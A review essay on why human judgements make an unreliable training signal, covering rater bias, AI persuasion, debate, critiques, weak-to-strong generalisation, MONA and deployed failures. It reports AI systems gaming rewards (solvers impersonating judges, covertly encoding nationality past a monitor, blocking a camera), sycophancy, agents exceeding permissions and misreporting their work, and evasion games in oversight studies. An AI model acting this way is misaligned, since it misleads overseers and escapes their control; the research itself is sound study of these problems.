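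The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human raters make regular, predictable errors. One participant explains that training makes undetected misrepresentations more common, because raters penalise the ones they catch and reward the ones they miss. He considers having people rate a fixed set of outcomes that the system did not produce, but notes that the system would exploit errors in the reward model trained on those ratings. He also points out that raters reward much that is actually good, so a trained system might end up with a mixture of aims.

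Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the preferences in its training data. Reversing 10% at random lowered the accuracy of a small reward model by only 0.9 percentage points, which developers might easily overlook. Reversing the 30% of preferences that were clearest flipped 23% of the model's own preferences, while reversing the 30% that were closest flipped 40%, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random. If people make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, an experiment with random errors will understate the damage.

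Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the labels had been reversed at random, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones under a reward model trained on the original labels. But the corrupted model's own scores for the chosen answers still rose with the number of candidates, so a rising learned utility is not evidence that the labels contained any information.

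Asking people to explain their choices may not expose bad labels. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and justify each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This shows that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, but not that their original choices were wrong, since the swap came afterwards.

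### Valuing unfamiliar things

People also misjudge outcomes that nobody has tried to disguise. Economists met this problem when they tried to value things with no market price, such as an unpolluted coast. In a *contingent valuation* survey, they describe a programme and ask people how much they would pay for it.

In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so the implied value per bird fell from 4 cents to about 0.04 cents. A utility function fitted to these answers would give a higher total value to two programmes that each save 2,000 birds ($160) than to one that saves 200,000 ($88).

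Defenders of contingent valuation blamed the survey. Michael Hanemann, in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994), pointed out that respondents had also read that the birds at stake were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, and may reasonably have seen little difference. Richard Carson's 1997 review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, found that in most surveys respondents said they would pay more for larger benefits. A panel for the US government, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point for assessing damages in court.

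The defence includes a good argument that better surveys reduce the problem. But a survey passes the usual test if people pay significantly more for a larger benefit, and the test doesn't specify how much more they should pay. Direct comparisons help when the options are similar, since almost anyone who sees both bird programmes side by side would choose to save 200,000. When people compare the birds with something different, such as a new hospital, the number of birds may again have little influence on the choice.

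People's preference between two bets can reverse depending on whether researchers ask them to choose one or to price each. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet offered a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the large-prize bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor experimental design caused the effect, but it persisted when they added real payments and other controls in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). An algorithm that learns from choices would therefore rank these bets in the opposite order from one that learns from prices. More data of either kind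 would only increase the algorithm's confidence in its ranking.

Judging an outcome that nobody has lived through also means predicting how it would feel. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing tenure, a permanent post. The predictions for the two outcomes differed by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale, while the happiness of former assistant professors who had won or lost tenure differed by about 0.5. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that such gaps arise partly because people misunderstand the question. When asked to predict their general happiness, they tend to predict their feelings about the event instead. Even so, anyone who fits a utility function to these predictions has to know whether they describe general happiness or feelings about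 the event.

People also make errors in judging risks, and they treat the same risk differently depending on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had students choose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of students who read the odds, but by 28% of those who learned the odds by drawing repeatedly from each option. Many in the second group had probably seen few large losses or none, since someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

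People who evaluate AI systems are likely to learn about risks both from experience and from descriptions. An evaluator who has watched a system work well for months may give too little weight to a rare disaster, while one who reads about the disaster may give it too much. Nobody has experienced the most extreme outcomes, so choice data about them can come only from people choosing between descriptions.

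### Judgements made after a system has argued its case

The system under evaluation may write those descriptions itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared the persuasive power of AI systems and people in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

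The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for bonuses. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

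The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

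If evaluators respond similarly, a system that explains its own proposals can change the labels it is trained on. Suppose 80% of evaluators would reject a plan after reading a neutral summary. If the system then talks to each of them and wins over 48% of the opponents, only 42% still reject the plan, and the majority label becomes "good". Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to persuade, but developers who collect labels after such conversations would reward persuasion even without giving that instruction.

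The effect could be smaller in practice. The participants judged political questions with no answer key, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. They were also online volunteers, and trained evaluators who earn more for correct verdicts might be harder to sway, although Wen's evaluators were paid this way and their error rates still rose.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Developers could therefore ask evaluators again after a delay, though training would then take months longer. They could also collect judgements before evaluators read the system's arguments, or limit how much the system can write. Each measure reduces the system's influence partly by giving evaluators less information from it. When an outcome is too complex to understand without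 an explanation, their judgements may so become less manipulated without becoming more accurate.

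## Experiments on human judgement assisted by AI

If a capable system can persuade evaluators to approve a bad plan, another system might be able to show them what is wrong with it. *Assisted judgement* is human evaluation with AI help, such as a list of an answer's flaws or a debate about whether it is right. Researchers hope it will let people judge outcomes they could not judge alone, so that developers can fit a learned utility function to mostly correct judgements.

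### Testing help against a known answer

An experiment on assisted judgement needs questions that the evaluators cannot answer but somebody else can. In *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers recruit people who lack some expertise, give them help from an AI model, and compare their judgements with those of experts or with an answer key. The help works if it brings the non-experts' judgements close to those of the experts.

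In an early experiment, Samuel Bowman and others (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested a simpler explanation for some of the gain. On factual questions, people may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right.

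Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 60%. A model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they would otherwise guess, they score 80%, which is better than either alone, without checking any of the model's answers. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

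Recchia and colleagues then tested 192 people on questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. All of them could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the model's answers by searching online, and some also followed a research plan that the model had written. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. An assistance method therefore has to do better than just accepting the model's answers, and many experiments do not test whether it does.

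### Critiques

A *critique* is an AI model's written assessment of what may be wrong with an answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who read critiques alongside summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who read only the summaries. The models also invent flaws, so a longer list is not always better. *FindTheFlaws* therefore collects solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so that researchers can check whether a critique points to a real one.

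When a critique is hard to check, people can critique the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on maths questions from China's university entrance exam. A language model's answers were right 46.1% of the time. People who critiqued those answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued the model's own critiques were right 56.3% of the time. Critiquing helped people do better than a model that was better than they were at answering the questions, though they were still often wrong.

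In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic helps a judge, using weaker language models in place of human judges. A strong model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A critic said whether it agreed with each solution and why, and the weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, only the solver gave an argument.

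The judges were scored by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. A judge who approved everything when 75% of solutions were right would be 75% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 43%. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two. One critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further argument between solver and critic had no measurable effect.

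In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. The hypothesis suggests a difficulty with extreme outcomes, because a judge can run a program on an input that a critic says will break it but can't test whether a plan would ruin a society in 50 years.

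### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, a judge decides which is right, and the verdict determines the systems' rewards. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe a mixed record for debate. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. When no text was hidden, judges who used debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered on their own. Some of the early success may have come from debaters passing on evidence rather than exposing bad arguments.

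Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In total, 507 people took part across five conditions, and language models were the judges in others.

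| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The debate group's gain looks large partly because the group started at 41%, which is below chance. People who ignored the debate and chose at random would have improved to 50%. Confident judgements were more accurate, however. Among people who had read a debate, judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of the total. Developers who used only confident judgements would get more accurate labels, but most questions would have no label.

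*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar benefit among people who started above chance. Debate raised their accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among those who accepted the scientific consensus, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because the lone adviser in both studies often had to defend a false claim.

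Judges still respond to style in a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which devices such as jargon, fallacies and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

### Using debates to train a model

A method that helps judges on a fixed set of debates may fail once AI systems are trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A language model solved maths problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions. In ordinary training, the solver received a higher reward when the judge approved. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward rose by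 as much as the solver's fell. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Under ordinary training, the solver learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained such comments, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate. This stability is more useful than a slightly higher peak, because developers do not know when to stop training if nobody can measure the true utility.

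The result depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution, though letting the solver reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also had the judge compare two solutions, which is how developers usually collect choice data. The solver learned to exploit those comparisons faster than it learned to exploit single verdicts.

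### Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones

People may be able to judge parts of an outcome even when they cannot judge the whole. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises *iterated amplification* as producing a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. *Recursive reward modelling* does something similar with reward models. For a town plan, developers might first train separate reward models on people's judgements of noise levels, escape routes and building costs. Those models would help people to judge whole districts, and the resulting judgements would train another reward model to help with the entire plan.

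Errors can accumulate. If a verdict depends on 20 smaller judgements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. Some harms also arise only when changes are combined. Closing a bridge, moving a hospital and narrowing a road may each be acceptable, but together they could keep ambulances from reaching part of the town. People can judge such a combination only if someone asks about it.

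Debate can greatly reduce the checking that decomposition requires. If a claim is split into ten smaller ones, and each of those is split again, through six levels, the result is a million claims. The debaters follow a single disputed branch, so the judge may need to check only one of those claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large software change. The debaters narrow their dispute to which version of a library is in use, and a person can look that up without understanding the rest. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate, even when the problem is complex.

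### Obfuscated arguments

Following one branch works only if the honest debater can find the branch that contains the mistake. In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, dishonest debaters built arguments whose mistakes nobody could find, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Prime numbers provide an example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Her opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so he will probably challenge a true one. She can then divide that range again, and she wins even though both debaters know that her argument is wrong.

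Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the opponent has to do:

1. One system, the *prover*, splits the main claim into smaller ones.
2. The other, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that claim, and the steps repeat.
4. A person judges the last claim. The prover gains if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction she named.

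In the example, the estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor, which implies that the number is not prime. The prover could profit only if she knew which range deserves a higher or lower probability, and she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover to produce estimates she cannot exploit on average.

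The price is that some correct arguments also fail. To guarantee that an honest prover can win, the proof assumes *stability*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true answer, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, has a ρ of 4. A 1% doubt about each study then creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. But if an argument needs all of 100 steps to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could undermine it completely. Without stability, the protocol may reject a true claim, but a dishonest prover still cannot profit from a false one on average. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and contained an error in the main theorem, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.)

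Even stable arguments may give a weak training signal. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the claim is split. With ρ = 4 and five splits, this is about 0.0002, while the final round alone can add or subtract up to 1. The theorem also treats human answers to the smallest claims as correct. If people consistently misjudge those claims, an honest debater has to argue for the conclusion those mistakes support.

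### Strong models with weak supervisors

Another approach accepts that the labels will be poor and relies on the model to do better than its supervisor. In 2023, Collin Burns and others studied this *weak-to-strong generalisation* with small models in the role of people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, use it to label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. They also train a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

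(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on a weaker supervisor's labels can bring out features that the student learned in pretraining. The labels mainly indicate which of its existing concepts to use. Developers may have to stop training early, before the student also learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. This risk is serious with human supervisors, because people's mistakes follow patterns that a strong model could learn.

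Students have also learned from weak supervisors on longer tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), students recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance on simulated shopping, science experiments and household chores. The benefit shrinks in conditions that resemble the problem of extreme outcomes. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), students improved more when the supervisor was closer to them in size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, and the student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of them. A weak supervisor can therefore bring out a concept that works on familiar inputs, while the student still does worse than the supervisor on unfamiliar ones.

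### Oversight as the capability gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between overseer and system. Language models played four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop that from happening. The study measured the models' general ability by their Elo ratings on a public chatbot leaderboard. If these ratings alone determined the result of a game, a player rated 400 points below its opponent would win about one time in 11.

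| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge would win half of all debates by guessing. Encouragingly, more capable debaters were no better at fooling judges, while more capable judges were more accurate. In the programming game, by contrast, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did.

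These estimates already allow for overseeing in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The gap between the two models is smaller at each stage, but every stage must succeed. If each of three stages succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculate the best number of stages for each game and find that success generally falls as the overall gap grows. Their calculation treats the stages as independent and extends trends fitted to existing models. A model that wrongly passed one stage might make the next more likely to fail, which would make the true success rates lower.

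### Approving steps instead of outcomes

People who cannot judge a final outcome may still be able to judge whether the next step is sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system chooses each action to maximise the reward for that action plus all the rewards that follow. It can therefore learn a harmless-looking step whose only purpose is to make a later deception possible. *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast. The system maximises

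reward for this step + approval of this step,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on hidden tests.

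In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality without a monitor detecting it, by describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality made no difference. The third setting was a simple grid in which a program could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. The program learned to do this under ordinary training but not with MONA.

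The rule against using later results was essential. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the rewritten application on the decision a fixed model then made from it, the hidden signals returned. Overseers therefore cannot reward a step according to how it turns out, though this seems the natural way to correct a poor forecast.

MONA also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would struggle to learn such moves. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think monitoring is a better first choice. They expect MONA to be worth the loss in performance once systems can find strategies that people cannot evaluate.

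The method does not prevent deception within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that just listed the expected outputs. A system also still benefits from making a bad step sound good to its overseer. Developers would have to make each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately, but some decisions, such as releasing a new organism, cannot be divided into small, reversible steps.

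### Questions without an answer key

All of these methods had their success measured on questions that someone could already answer. Kenton and colleagues chose maths because they could check the results, and they warn that value judgements may behave differently, since a judge has no objective facts to test a persuasive argument against. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer, so it could compare how persuasive the debaters were but not whether they led the judge to the right verdict.

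Sandwiching has the same problem with extreme outcomes, because there are no experts to compare the evaluators with. These tests most resemble the part of a judgement that involves predicting consequences, such as whether a plan would cut off a town's water. Debate might settle that kind of question by leading people to a fact they can check. It might not settle whether permanent artificial bliss would be a good life, because two honest debaters could agree on every fact and still leave the judge unsure which concept of a good life to apply.

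## What deployed systems have shown

Companies have spent years optimising chatbots and social media feeds for what users choose, click on or rate highly. Deployed products lack the answer key that tests of assisted judgement need, so a fault in the learned utility function goes undetected unless somebody notices its effects. The advantage of evidence from these products is that it comes from people using them for their own purposes, often in enormous numbers. However, much of it consists of companies' accounts of their own products.

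### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company saw risks to mental health in this behaviour, and later realised how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

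OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

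Changing the weights on two rewards can make a model more flattering even if neither reward changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while users' ratings score it 0.5 above. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores 0.22 higher overall. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training makes flattery more common.

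The checks before release gave mixed results. Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

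The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just begun to use as a reward in training. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. Soares had warned of this weakness in test sets.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

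In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a rating given seconds after an answer, but someone who never learns that advice was bad may stay satisfied with it. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let some volunteers try new versions early. It committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

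In this case, real users' approval rose with behaviour that the developers, and many users on reflection, considered worse. OpenAI altered several things at once, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the change came from the new reward.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies also infer what people want from their behaviour. Most of their revenue comes from advertising (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025), so they have a reason to show whatever keeps people on the platform. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Researchers call wishes inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences* and wishes people express when asked *stated preferences*.

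*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user with the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the algorithm's posts. The researchers collected the newest posts separately. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. They also judged each post's emotions and, if it was political, its hostility.

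The table compares the algorithm's posts with the newest ones. The last column is a rough translation that treats the answers as normally distributed.

| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations | Chance that a random post from the algorithm scores higher than a random newest post |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants posts like it (all posts) | +0.06 | 52% |
| Reader wants posts like it (political posts) | −0.18 | 45% |
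| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | 63% |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 | 45% |

Twitter's own experiments found that its ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than newest-first order did. Judged by what people said they wanted, the algorithm was, on average across all posts, barely better than newest-first order, and for political posts it was worse.

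Milli and colleagues then ranked the posts collected for each person, about twenty in all, by stated preference and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. However, nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Asking people what they want therefore corrected one error but may have introduced another, if people would on reflection prefer to hear from both sides. Breaking ties between equally wanted posts in favour of those without hostility greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

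About half of those twenty posts came from the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from could get different results. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured reactions to single posts, and Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found ranking had no significant effect on people's hostility to the other side.

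In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants blamed the algorithms for putting engagement before quality. When they designed a feed for an imaginary user, they found it more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement, and its sources were more reliable. Kim and colleagues excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so the study cannot show how common the gap is. Participants may also have found it easier to choose for somebody else than to resist an irritating headline themselves.

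Better objectives need not make a product less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed and one that reduced the influence of extreme users. The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly, and more to constructive conversation. Data from roughly 20 million posts and weekly surveys showed that it reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment. The designers could add the missing attributes to the objective because they already knew which ones were missing.

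### Rewards with unintended effects

Developers of chatbots and AI agents also use automatic scores, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. Wang and colleagues distinguish the faults of these scores from those of learned preferences. A reward fitted to people's choices may favour an authoritative tone or neat formatting because people tended to approve of answers that had them. A checker of final answers does not have these biases, but it covers only a narrow part of what people want. It gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a sound proof. Such failures show what happens when a system is strongly optimised for an incomplete objective, but they could occur even if developers could infer people's preferences perfectly. They are therefore only indirect evidence about learning a utility function from choices.

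Some disclosed failures are hard to assign to either group. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced this to a reward for a playful style, which it used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to answers to the same problem that did not. The account leaves open whether OpenAI had fitted the reward to human choices or written it some other way.

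The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without the Nerdy instructions as in answers given with them. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, which can strengthen a habit, and OpenAI found many goblins among the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered its data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its programming tool, Codex.

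Someone comparing two answers would have had little reason to reject one for a single "little goblin". The problem was how often "goblin" appeared across millions of answers, which comparisons of individual answers do not measure. This problem was unusually easy to investigate because anyone can count how often a word appears. A slight bias in a model's medical or marital advice could spread in the same way and be much harder to find.

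### Repairs and relapses

Developers have often fixed failures once they identified them. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the company's products, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0%.

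OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* attributes the model's better behaviour to changes throughout its training, including how answers were graded during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a substantial improvement, though much smaller than on the evaluation inspired by the break-in. A critical essay, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that the largest gains were in areas close to that incident and that misbehaviour in more realistic settings remained comparable. A score of 0% in a limited number of attempts does not rule out rare failures.

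In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised task without checking with the user. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had performed worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name.

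GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and reducing "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. A reward for completed tasks could produce this pattern, since an agent that gets past an obstacle earns the reward whether or not the user would have allowed it. But OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it announced the cancellation, so it was unclear whether learned preferences, automatic scores or something else was responsible. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company treated the case as separate from its recent pause in training its most powerful models and hoped to build later models on the same base.

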